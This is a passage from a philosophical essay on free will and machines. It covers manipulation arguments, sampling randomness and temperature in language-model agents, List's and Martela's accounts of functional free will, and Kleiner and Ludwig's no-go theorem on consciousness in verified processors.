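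The chess program responds to some reasons: it castles when its king is exposed and looks for another move when the rook is blocked. But it cannot recognise that it should lose on purpose to cheer up a sick child, so it lacks the moral part of guidance control. Randomness is not part of the account, so adding a random source such as a Geiger counter would not supply what is missing.

Fischer does not argue against the consequence argument itself. He says that determinism may rule out alternatives without ruling out responsibility. To block this move, van Inwagen offers a version of the argument that replaces "no one has a choice about" with "no one is even partly responsible for". In Ravizza's counterexample to the corresponding version of rule β, Betty sets off explosives on a glacier and starts an avalanche that crushes an enemy camp. Unknown to her, ice was already breaking loose and would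 have caused an avalanche that crushed the camp at the same moment. Nobody is responsible for the ice breaking loose, or for the fact that if it breaks loose, the camp is crushed. Yet Betty is responsible for the crushing of the camp.

This shows that the rule has exceptions, but Betty's case involves two separate routes to the same outcome. In a deterministic world, the past produces an action through the agent's deliberation, so there is only one route, and an incompatibilist can restrict the rule to such cases.

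| Account | What freedom or responsibility requires | What it rejects in the consequence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | That the agent would have acted otherwise if she had chosen to | The fixity of the past or of the laws, or else rule β, depending on the meaning of "no choice" |
| Taylor and Dennett | Among other things, an ability that shows in slightly varied circumstances | The fixity of the past, when "could" covers slightly different starting states |
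| Frankfurt | That the agent acts for her own reasons, even without alternatives | No numbered step, only the inference from having no choice to not being responsible |
| Fischer and Ravizza | That the action comes from the agent's own process, which responds to reasons | The same inference, and the version of rule β for responsibility |

### When a designer fixes the choice

All of these accounts have to deal with the possibility that somebody arranged for the agent to satisfy their conditions. This is easy to imagine with machines. A programmer who wants her chess program to lose a certain game can try different seeds until it fails to castle. If the program castles with 40% of seeds, she will need fewer than two tries on average. She would need about a million to fix twenty independent choices, each with a one-in-two chance. When the program then plays as she planned, it is natural to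 hold her responsible for the loss.

Derk Pereboom makes a similar argument about people, most fully in *Living without Free Will* (2001). Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. He acts on desires he endorses and would have refrained if the reasons against killing her had seemed to him much stronger, so he satisfies the leading compatibilist conditions. Pereboom tells the story four times:

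1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain from a distance and produce the selfish reasoning that leads him to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life so that he would later reason this way.
3. His family and community trained him so strictly in childhood that he came to reason this way.
4. He grew up in the ordinary way, but the world is deterministic and the past made his reasoning and decision inevitable.

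Most people judge that Plum is not responsible in the first story. Pereboom finds no difference between each story and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth. Pereboom argues that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), uses only one unusual case. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants an event to happen thirty years later. She works out that a zygote with the right constitution, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about after rational deliberation. She makes the zygote, which grows into Ernie, and he does what she planned. The argument has two premises: Ernie does not act freely, and he does not differ in any relevant way from a normally conceived person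 in the same universe. If both premises are true, nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely. Mele does not endorse this conclusion.

For human beings Diana is a fantasy, but every computer has designers, so a machine looks much more like Ernie than a person does.

Some compatibilists accept that manipulated agents are not responsible and look for a relevant difference between them and ordinary agents. Michael McKenna calls this the soft line. Fischer and Ravizza can say that the reasoning in Pereboom's first story is not Plum's own, since other people produce it from moment to moment. They would find this harder to say of Ernie, who had thirty years to make his character his own in the same way as everyone else.

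Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling offers another soft-line reply. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he contrasts remote control with ballistic trajectories. A drone pilot can correct the drone's course at any time, but someone who throws a stone causes its flight and cannot steer it afterwards. By this standard, the past controls nobody, because it has no aims and corrects nothing. A programmer who starts her program and walks away does not control it either, at least if she cannot foresee what it will do.

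But Diana can foresee everything, so she doesn't need to make corrections later. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias suggested in 2017 that what matters is how firmly an action depends on someone else's intention. If Diana had wanted a different event, she would have made a different zygote and got a different action, and this would hold across many changes in Ernie's circumstances. An ordinary person's actions don't depend this firmly on anything in her past. Pereboom would answer with a variation in which a machine that nobody designed comes into existence by chance and does to Plum exactly what the neuroscientists did. He thinks Plum is still not responsible, even though no one intended his action.

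Other compatibilists take a hard line and hold that the manipulated agent can be responsible. McKenna's 2008 reply to Pereboom starts from the fourth story, where it is far from obvious that Plum is not responsible. If adjacent stories do not differ in any way that matters, then it isn't obvious in the first story either, given how much like an ordinary person Plum must still be after the neuroscientists' work. Fischer takes a hard line about Ernie. A child whose parents had no plans for what he would do thirty years later could be responsible for doing it, and Fischer does not see how a plan in somebody else's mind could change that. Frankfurt had already argued in the 1970s that a person and the manipulator who shaped him can both be fully responsible for the same action.

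The hard line seems more defensible for Ernie than for Plum in the first story. If two men have the same character, deliberate in the same way and would respond to the same reasons, it is strange to call one of them unfree only because a goddess arranged his conception. But an incompatibilist can agree that the two men are equally free or unfree, and will say that neither is free.

The case of the programmer who picks the seed also challenges Taylor and Dennett's claim that a quantum source adds nothing worthwhile, because with a quantum source she could no longer choose in advance the game in which her program fails to castle. A compatibilist can reply that an unknown seed would work just as well, such as one the computer takes from its clock at a moment the programmer does not know. The program would still be deterministic, but she would no longer control its choices. Dennett traces the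 appeal of unpredictability to agents' need to keep some of their thinking private from others who would manipulate them. He thinks many people have inflated this need into a wish for absolute unpredictability.

Pereboom would not count either change as enough, because in his view a clock reading and a click of the Geiger counter are both further factors beyond the program's control.

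## Language-model agents: random sampling and functional free will

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually draws a pseudo-random number for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Many companies now turn such models into agents by adding software that treats some of the model's output as commands, such as to search a database or change a file. The software carries out the commands, adds the results to the text and runs the model again.

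A language model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced, so one different token can lead an agent to act differently. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. Given the same message from the same customer, the agent may look up the account in one run and pass the case to a person in another.

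### From scores to a token

The model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands. This step uses no random numbers. The program then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the programmer chooses. Suppose the support agent has only three options, each a single token, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula doubles every score before taking the exponentials, which makes the highest-scoring option more probable.

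| Option | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Pass the case to a person | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Ask the customer a question | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

To choose an option, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.665, passes the case on if it is from 0.665 to 0.910, and asks a question if it is higher.

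A toy generator can supply the draw. It multiplies the seed by 21, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits. A seed of 3 gives 70, so the draw is 0.70 and the agent passes the case on. Starting again from 3 gives the same draw, and the agent makes the same choice. A seed of 5 gives 112, so the draw is 0.12 and the agent looks up the order. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent looks up the order with either seed, because 0.70 is now below the first boundary.

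Real generators use much larger numbers, but they repeat in the same way. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, older language model, gives each a generator with the same seed, and checks that both write the same 40 tokens. The two copies behave like Taylor and Dennett's chess programs after a cold start.

### Identical requests at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead pick the token with the highest score. Identical requests often get different answers at this setting, even though the program draws no random number.

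In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. Its paper *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

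The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100, and adding the second 0.4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101. A language model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can slightly change a score. If the top two tokens have almost equal scores, this can swap them.

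The engineers traced the variation to the number of requests that the server handles together, known as the batch size. The software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the answer one person gets can depend on how many other people are using the service. Many people had blamed the order in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor happen to finish their work, but the engineers found that this was not the cause. When they multiplied the same two matrices on such a processor 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

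The engineers then rewrote the relevant routines so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with similar routines. SGLang also lets users send a seed with each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero too.

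In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) later ran a small model, with half a billion parameters, on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed the leading token at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were among the 1,405 steps where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. In a further comparison of numerical formats, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits produced 320 changes, and a 32-bit format produced none.

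*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from work of this kind that exact repeatability in large models is a solvable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the effect may also matter above temperature zero, because it shifts the probabilities. If the support agent's draw falls very close to the boundary at 0.665, a slight shift in that boundary could change what the agent does, even with the same seed.

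### Is any of this irreducible randomness?

The seed determines the sampling draws and the batch determines the rounding differences, so neither is irreducibly random. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty prefer to describe the rounding differences as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than as noise. In their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which would be odd if the cause were random.

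Undetermined events outside a language model can still affect it. The batch size depends on when other customers send their requests, which undetermined events in their brains may influence. The support agent is then like Hadley's tea-drinking figure with the clock, which responds by rule to when someone drops a coin.

Indeterminism could also enter through the seed. If the programmer has not set one, the program may take it from the operating system, which can collect it from electrical noise. If this noise is undetermined, the past did not fix the seed, but every later draw still follows from it. The only undetermined event then occurred before the agent read the customer's message. That is too early for Kane, who requires indeterminism throughout the agent's efforts to choose, and for Balaguer, who requires it at the moment of choice.

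An engineer could solve the timing problem by replacing the generator with a quantum source, so that no past event determines any draw. This randomness fits the libertarian theories better than a stray bit flip does, because a sampler rarely picks an option with a low score. An agent could also use the quantum source to draft several plans and then choose among them by a fixed rule, as in the two-stage model.

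Kane and Balaguer would still find something missing, because the draw does not come from two competing efforts of the agent and is not a conscious decision. The luck objection also clearly applies, since on about a quarter of replays the agent would pass the case on simply because the number fell between 0.665 and 0.910.

### List's three conditions

List does not look for freedom in randomness of either kind. He proposes three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and together sufficient for free will, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

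- *Intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List explains causal control with two conditionals. When he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" controls the movement if he would not have raised his arm without the intention, and if he would also have raised it in other, similar circumstances in which he had the intention. The exact state of his neurons is too fine-grained to control the movement in this sense, because he would usually still have raised his arm if his neurons had fired slightly differently.

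List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to think it does. When political scientists explain how someone voted, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them based on her preferences and picked one. This explanation makes no sense unless the voter had alternatives. List thinks that if explanations of this kind are the best available for an AI system, that is good evidence that the system also has alternatives.

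List's view goes beyond Dennett's, who at times *defined* an agent as anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. List worries that this definition makes agency depend on the observer. He instead treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much.

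Researchers disagree about whether language models meet even the first condition. Emily Bender and her colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021, because their output fits the statistics of their input. A model whose statements vary from user to user may have no stable beliefs. List responds with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that training might produce accurate beliefs about the world as a by-product, because such beliefs could help a model predict the next token. He also cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found single units in language models that reliably track places and dates. This is evidence of representation, but beliefs must also guide action, and the study as List reports it does not address whether these representations do.

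### Four micro-states

The second condition looks hardest for a deterministic program to meet, since its complete state allows only one next step. List replies that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. A system's *micro-state* is its state down to every bit, and its *macro-state* is its state in terms of what it believes, wants and is considering. Many micro-states can realise the same macro-state.

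The support agent can illustrate this with four micro-states:

| Micro-state | What the bits contain | Macro-state | Next micro-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | The refund request, and a generator about to produce 0.12 | Considering the refund request | m₃ |
| m₂ | The same request, and a generator about to produce 0.70 | Considering the refund request | m₄ |
| m₃ | A command to look up the order | Looking up the order | Fixed by the rule |
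| m₄ | A command to pass the case to a person | Passing the case to a person | Fixed by the rule |

Every micro-state has exactly one successor, so the agent is deterministic at the micro-level. But m₁ and m₂ realise the same macro-state, since in both the agent has read the same message, has the same goal and gives its options the same scores. From this macro-state it can either look up the order or pass the case on, so it is indeterministic at the macro-level. List argues that the alternatives that matter for free will are those at the level where people describe agents and their choices.

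The opposite happens in a processor, where the bits can follow a fixed rule even if the exact voltages are undetermined. So whether a system is deterministic can depend on the level at which it is described.

List's proposal resembles Taylor and Dennett's test with different seeds, but it better answers Steward's complaint that the test changes the situation. List keeps the agent's beliefs and goals as they actually are. Only details that a description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out may vary.

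### Whether the macro-level only hides information

An engineer who can read the generator's memory knows that the agent is in m₂ and will pass the case on. She may think the other option exists only for people who leave out some of the facts. If she is right, the agent's two options are no more open than the two sides of the coin under the cup.

List replies that a correct low-level description does not make a high-level one false. A neuroscientist can describe a voter as a mass of firing cells, but it is still true that the voter chose a party because she liked its tax policy. If explaining a system well requires us to treat it as an agent with options, then it has those options, whether or not the underlying processes are deterministic. On this view free will exists only at the level of agents, so the engineer cannot determine whether the system has it by reading the generator's memory.

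The reply succeeds against the charge of ignorance. When the support agent considers a refund request, either of two actions can follow, regardless of what anyone knows. The engineer does not change that by learning that the agent is in m₂ this time. However, macro-level indeterminism of this kind is common. A tossed coin, described only as being in the air, can land on either side, and a cloudy morning can turn wet or stay dry. Coins and mornings do not have free will, and List would agree, because they are not agents. His account therefore has to rely heavily on agency and control.

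The reply is less successful against the consequence argument. Being in m₄ amounts to passing the case on, so if the past and the laws of nature put the agent in m₂, and m₂ leads to m₄, the agent passes the case on. An incompatibilist will ask how an agent that has no choice about the past, the laws or their consequences can have a choice about passing the case on. List can say that "could" means something else at the macro-level, but compatibilists have always made this kind of reply, and people who accept the consequence argument will want a reason to think that his meaning is the one that matters for freedom.

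The emphasis on explanation also causes a difficulty. List says that good explanations of actions are contrastive, in that they explain why, for example, a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. The support agent in m₂ passed the case on instead of looking up the order because the draw was 0.70, which is a micro-level fact. Macro-level facts explain why both options were open and why the agent would pass the case on about a quarter of the time, but not why it did so on this occasion.

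In other cases, the macro-level does explain why the agent chose one option rather than another. List orders a soft drink instead of wine because he dislikes alcohol. But then it is doubtful that any micro-state realising his actual preferences and beliefs would lead him to order wine. List thinks he is still able to choose wine, which requires either at least one such micro-state or an account of ability that does not depend on micro-states in this way. The four-state picture shows alternatives most clearly when the agent's reasons leave the choice open, which is also when those reasons explain the outcome least.

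### Why a simple chess computer fails the test

List attributes free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behavior clearly better than not doing so. Without this requirement, his conditions might seem to give free will to almost anything with a goal. A thermostat could be said to "believe" that the room is cold, "want" it warmer and "choose" to switch on the heating, but it is easy to explain as a mechanical device. A simple chess computer considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best, but List thinks the rule that takes each position to the next is enough to explain it.

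This is more convincing for the thermostat than for the chess computer. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible chess positions, so nobody could write out the rule position by position. In practice, one has to say that the computer makes the move with the highest score, which brings back the language of options and goals. List concedes in a footnote that someone might raise this objection.

List adds that if an AI system is so complex that explaining it without goals and choices is practically infeasible, it may qualify for free will as people do. Complexity might separate a language-model agent from a simple chess computer, but both apply a fixed procedure to their input. The standard also seems to depend on how well people can explain the system. If researchers invented a tool that made the inner workings of language models easy to follow, a model that had free will would not lose it because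 of the tool. He can reply that the earlier explanation was only evidence of free will, and that the tool showed it to be misleading. But then the difficulty of explaining today's models without mentioning goals is weak evidence that they have free will, since it may only reflect how little anyone understands them yet.

### Martela on Voyager and a fictional drone

List aims to provide criteria and does not try to decide whether any existing system meets them. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argues that agents combining a language model with memory, planning and the means to act have what he calls *functional* free will. He told ZME Science that he was following the news about language models when it occurred to him that they fulfil the three conditions.

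Martela considers two cases. Voyager, from 2023, is an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. It sets itself tasks, writes small programs to carry them out, and revises those programs when the game reports a problem. The other case, Spitenik, is a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*.

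Suppose Voyager digs for iron in the game. A natural explanation is that it aims to make an iron pickaxe, that it could have looked for food instead, and that it dug because it had planned to. This explanation ascribes a goal, an alternative and causal control to Voyager, which are the three conditions for functional free will. Martela thinks that people have to explain such agents this way to understand and predict what the agents do, and he concludes that the agents have free will in this functional sense.

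This is an argument from the best explanation. Martela did not test whether people predict Voyager's behaviour better when they treat it as a free agent. A test could give one group only Voyager's goals and surroundings, give another its software and the instructions in its prompts, and ask both to predict its next task. The drone is hypothetical, so it has no behaviour to explain and cannot add evidence of this kind. The example shows what Martela's view implies about a machine with certain abilities.

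The argument for Voyager also depends on there being no good rival explanation. Nobody would explain its digging by listing the bits in a data centre, but an engineer could explain it at a level between bits and goals, by saying that the software prompted the language model for a new task, that the prompt listed the items Voyager had, and that the model's reply mentioned a pickaxe. This account is short and more useful than talk of goals to someone repairing the program, but it might be worse at predicting what Voyager will do in an unfamiliar part of the game. Martela's conclusion requires the account in terms of goals to predict better than the engineer's, not just to be a convenient way of talking.

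List agrees with much of this but disagrees about terms. Martela separates functional free will from *physical* free will, in which an agent's intentions would alter the chain of physical causes, and he does not claim that Voyager has the physical kind. List thinks this contrast could make functional free will look like a lesser version of real free will. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with.

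### Acting when prompted

Sven Nyholm objects that AI systems do not really act on their own. In a 2018 paper that List discusses, he argues that people start, supervise and manage what the machines do, so it is better to speak of collaborations between humans and robots. List answers that a system may have free will while it is making choices and be on standby the rest of the time, like an animal in hibernation.

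The work that companies now give agents adds substance to List's answer. Hydari and Iqbal describe GitHub's Copilot agent, which takes an assigned task, works through a project's files and prepares code changes for review. Other agents write a program to analyse data, run it, read the error message, correct the program and summarise the results. A person chooses the task, but the agent decides which files to open and what kind of repair to attempt, and two runs on the same task may differ in both.

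These examples show that an agent can make many selections in a row without a new instruction. Nyholm's objection still has some force, because a person sets the task and, in the case of the code, can reject the result. But employees also work on assigned tasks under review, and few people would say that this takes away their free will. The objection is stronger if it is about where the agent's goals come from.

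### Whose goals they are

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, argues that his conditions describe only *functional autonomy*, the ability to pursue given ends flexibly without constant human intervention. On the paper's account, *strong free will* also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values. The paper holds that this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, whereas List holds that free will does not require consciousness. *Moral responsibility* requires sensitivity to norms. The paper places all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy.

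List's third condition requires an agent's intentions to be the causes that make the difference to its actions, so the critique is wrong that he treats macro-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal force. The critique also cites two papers under List's name that do not appear in his own references, so it may not be based on the published version of his argument.

The critique's more serious complaint, which draws on Kane, is that a goal written by a developer does not become the system's own, however cleverly the system pursues it. List responds to demands of this sort by arguing that nobody controls everything that shaped their character, and that judges do not require such control before holding someone responsible for a crime. This is a good reply to anyone who demands total control over their own past, but Kane requires only that some of an agent's earlier undetermined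 choices helped form the motives it acts on now.

The Sharif proposal faces its own problem, because an agent that revises its goals in light of its values must get those values from somewhere. A language model gets them from training and instructions. If that disqualifies the model, a defender of the proposal has to explain why upbringing does not disqualify people. Kane can answer by pointing to self-forming actions. Without that answer, requiring the ability to revise goals does not rule out free will in a deterministic program, because a program can revise its goals by rule.

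The critique also warns that developers could use List's account to escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. That would be a bad consequence, but it does not follow from his account. List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought, so on his view other primates may have free will without being morally responsible for what they do. One agent's free will also does not excuse another agent. A company that sends an employee to deceive customers shares the blame, even if the employee acted freely.

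The warning applies better to Martela. He also says that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, but he thinks that responsibility may move from the developer to the agent. He therefore concludes that developers need to give their systems a moral compass from the start and should know enough moral philosophy to do it well. That advice makes sense whether or not the agents are free, because people who build a drone that selects its own targets have reason to care how it selects them even if it has no free will.

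## Consciousness on a verified chip: Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem

Premise 3 of the numbered argument concerns what engineers shut out of digital computers. Johannes Kleiner of the University of Munich and Tim Ludwig of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have made a claim of this kind mathematically exact, though about consciousness rather than free will. In *The case for neurons* (*Neuroscience of Consciousness*, 2024), they prove that if consciousness is *dynamically relevant*, meaning roughly that it affects how a system's states change over time, then no AI system on today's processors is conscious. They call this a no-go theorem, a term from physics for a proof that certain assumptions rule something out. They do not claim to have shown that consciousness is dynamically relevant, and they offer the theorem as a reason to investigate whether it is.

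### A car's load and the colour of its seats

Kleiner and Ludwig explain dynamical relevance with a simple theory that predicts a car's path across a parking lot from its initial position and velocity and the forces on its steering wheel and pedals. The theory leaves out the car's load and the colour of its seats. The load is dynamically relevant relative to this theory, because a heavy box in the boot changes the path and may determine whether the car tips over in a sudden swerve. Seat colour is dynamically irrelevant because it doesn't affect the path, though it might be relevant relative to a richer theory that includes the driver's psychology.

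For consciousness, the comparison is with a *reference theory*, which comes from physics, neuroscience or another science and describes a system without mentioning consciousness. Let k_T be the sequence of states that a reference theory T predicts from a certain starting state. Let k_M|T be the sequence that a theory of consciousness M predicts from the same start, translated into the terms of T. According to M, consciousness is dynamically relevant relative to T if, whenever a system is conscious,

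k_M|T ≠ k_T

The theorem assumes that this holds for the true theory of consciousness, whatever that is, and at least one reference theory.

The word "whenever" makes the condition demanding. Suppose a woman's consciousness altered her brain activity during difficult decisions but had no effect while she listened to music. Her consciousness would sometimes make a difference, but it would not be dynamically relevant by this definition, so the theorem would not apply.

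### From verified bits to a contradiction

Kleiner and Ludwig first give an informal version of the argument:

- A1: Verification ensures that nothing changes what a processor computes, because it precludes or suppresses any effect that would.
- A2: If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, some effect changes what the system computes.
- A3: AI systems run on processors.
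- C: Therefore, if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

A2 is the doubtful step, because consciousness might affect a chip without changing any bits. Suppose physics predicts 0.80 volts on a wire and consciousness raises this to 0.85 volts. If the next gate reads both voltages as 0, the computation stays the same. The formal proof has to deal with cases like this.

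It starts from two equations, one for each stage at which engineers check a processor:

k_physics|bits = k_spec (1)

k_actual|bits = k_spec (2)

Here k_spec is the sequence of bits that the specification prescribes, k_physics is the sequence of physical states predicted by the most fundamental reference theory, which for practical purposes is quantum theory, and k_actual is what actually happens. The sign "|bits" means that the physical states are translated into bits. Equation (1) means that the design produces the specified bits if the electrons behave as quantum theory predicts. Equation (2) means that the manufactured chip produces the specified bits however its electrons actually behave.

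If consciousness is dynamically relevant at the level of bits, a conscious chip would produce different bits from those in its specification. Equation (2) rules this out, so the chip is not conscious.

For other cases, Kleiner and Ludwig prove that if consciousness is dynamically relevant (makes a difference) at one level of description, it is also relevant at every lower level that translates into it. For example, identical sequences of voltages translate into identical bits, so a difference in the bits requires a difference in the voltages. They therefore need to consider only relevance relative to fundamental physics in their proof.

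It also needs an assumption about what "conscious AI" means. Kleiner and Ludwig take the question to be whether the system's *computation* is conscious. If it is, then any physical process in the chip that carries out the same computation is conscious too. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that consciousness is dynamically relevant relative to fundamental physics and that some AI system is conscious.
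2. By the definition of dynamical relevance, the system's actual physical states differ from those that physics predicts.
3. By equation (2), its actual bits are nevertheless the specified ones.
4. By equation (1), the states that physics predicts would give the same bits.
5. Since the system's consciousness depends only on its computation, it would also be conscious if its physical states were exactly as physics predicts.
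6. But dynamical relevance implies that nothing is conscious while its states are exactly as physics predicts, which is a contradiction.

In the example, the chip with 0.85 volts on the wire computes the same thing as one with 0.80 volts, so either both are conscious or neither is. The second chip does only what physics predicts, so it cannot be conscious, and neither can the first.

Verification contributes much less to the argument here than in the simple case. Both equations are consistent with a wire at 0.85 volts, so the contradiction depends on the assumption that only the computation matters. Someone who thinks consciousness resides in a chip's electric fields could reject that assumption while accepting dynamical relevance and both equations. Kleiner and Ludwig can answer that she is describing conscious silicon, not a conscious AI system. That is a reasonable way to use the words,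 but she already denied that computations as such are conscious, so she learns little from the theorem.

### Locked to a specification

Kleiner and Ludwig deny that their theorem rules out consciousness in every deterministic system, an implication that some might see as a reason to reject it. In their view, a chip can't be conscious because engineers have forced it to follow a formal system that takes no account of consciousness.

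Suppose a law of nature made the voltage across certain neurons one millivolt higher than physics would otherwise predict whenever a brain is conscious. The brain's consciousness would then be dynamically relevant, but the brain could still be deterministic, with its complete state and this law fixing every later state. Conversely, a processor with a quantum noise source can be undetermined even if engineers have verified that it follows specified probabilities.

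| | Locked to a specification that ignores consciousness | Not locked to such a specification |
|---|---|---|
| The past fixes what happens | An ordinary processor | A brain under the imaginary law |
| The past does not fix what happens | A processor verified to pick options at random with set probabilities | A brain in which consciousness changes the probabilities of quantum events |

Prisco's original argument concerned the first row of the table, whereas the theorem concerns the first column.

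Kleiner and Ludwig say that their framework covers probabilistic processors, because a state in it may be a probability distribution. Suppose the customer-support agent runs on such a processor, verified to give it a 24.5% chance of handing a case to a person. Consciousness might determine that the agent hands over *this* case, but over many similar cases the agent would still have to hand over about 24.5%. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that this leaves enough room for consciousness to have an effect, since they expect its effects to be systematic. This doubt goes beyond their theorem, because the proof does not exclude a consciousness that selects outcomes without changing any probability. Such a consciousness is not dynamically relevant if the states are probability distributions.

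They give a similar answer to the objection that verification is imperfect. Real chips sometimes depart from their specifications, so equation (2) is not exactly true of them. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that these departures are mostly random in timing and size, and so are unlikely to give consciousness the systematic influence it would need. Some hardware faults are systematic, because a defect may show up only with certain data or at a certain temperature. But nobody has found a fault that depends on whether the program is conscious, and it would be a strange coincidence if manufacturing defects produced one. The answer is convincing, although it makes the conclusion about real chips plausible but not proven.

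Quantum computers are harder to assess, because engineers have not settled how to verify them. Any method will probably rely on the concept of measurement, which the basic equation of quantum theory does not explain. Some philosophers have explored the view that consciousness causes quantum states to collapse during measurement. If that is right, consciousness might be able to affect what a verified quantum computer does. If consciousness has nothing to do with measurement, Kleiner and Ludwig expect verification to exclude its effects, as it does on an ordinary chip. On this account, random events alone would not be enough to make quantum computers free, though Prisco hoped they might be.

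### The functionalist's answer

The main assumption is least attractive to computational functionalists. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) defines their view as the claim that implementing the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. It also describes an earlier study in which Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assumed this view and concluded that people could realistically build conscious AI systems in the near term.

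A functionalist does not expect consciousness to interfere with a program. If being conscious is carrying out a certain computation, a chip that carries it out exactly as specified is conscious. Its consciousness can still help explain its behavior. In Taylor and Dennett's example, a chess program's deeper search explains why it wins, but every move follows the program because the search is part of it. Similarly, a functionalist can say that without consciousness the chip would have behaved differently, because it would have been running a different program.

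Kleiner and Ludwig sometimes seem to count this as dynamical relevance. One of their examples is a theory that consciousness is a specific cognitive function, which an unconscious system would lack. Another is global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a network of neurons that makes information available across the brain. Organisms with a workspace process information differently from organisms without one, and Kleiner and Ludwig infer that the theory makes consciousness dynamically relevant.

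Their formal definition compares two predictions about the *same* system from the same starting state, rather than comparing a system that has a workspace with one that lacks it. Suppose a chip runs a workspace program and the functionalist is right that the chip is therefore conscious. The starting state already includes the workspace, as stored instructions and data. The specification predicts every later bit, and the true theory of consciousness predicts the same bits, adding only that the chip is conscious. Because the two predictions agree on the bits, consciousness is not dynamically relevant at that level.

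The lemma does not allow a functionalist to make consciousness relevant by choosing a less complete reference theory, like the one in the car example. A theory of the brain that left out the workspace would make wrong predictions about brains that have one, and consciousness would then be relevant relative to that theory. But the lemma assumes that when fundamental physics predicts a sequence of states, the higher-level reference theory predicts the translation of that sequence. The simple car theory fails this requirement when there is a box in the boot, because the physics of all the atoms, including the box's, gives the path of a loaded car. The car's load is dynamically relevant in the informal sense, but not in the sense that the theorem requires.

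The lemma also shows how strong the assumption is. If consciousness is dynamically relevant relative to any permitted reference theory, it is dynamically relevant relative to the fundamental one. The physical states of every conscious brain then depart from what that theory predicts. If the theory is quantum theory, every conscious person is an exception to it. Kleiner and Ludwig accept that their fundamental reference theory may not be the true one, and that whether it can be depends on whether consciousness is dynamically relevant. They call dynamical relevance a weak assumption because several other views imply it, such as the view that consciousness has non-physical effects on the brain, but this shows only that it is no stronger than those views.

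The definition therefore puts ordinary functionalism outside the theorem's scope without implying that functionalism is false. Kleiner and Ludwig say something similar about biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious. They note that their definition excludes cases in which consciousness is only an enabling condition, as it would be if a certain physical state could not arise without it. It also excludes grounding, in which one thing holds in virtue of another. A biological naturalist may therefore accept or reject dynamical relevance, and by the same reasoning a functionalist may reject it. Butlin and Long's conclusion is then compatible with the theorem, because their conclusion applies if consciousness consists in computation, while the theorem applies if consciousness changes what physics would otherwise predict.

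### Reasons for accepting the assumption

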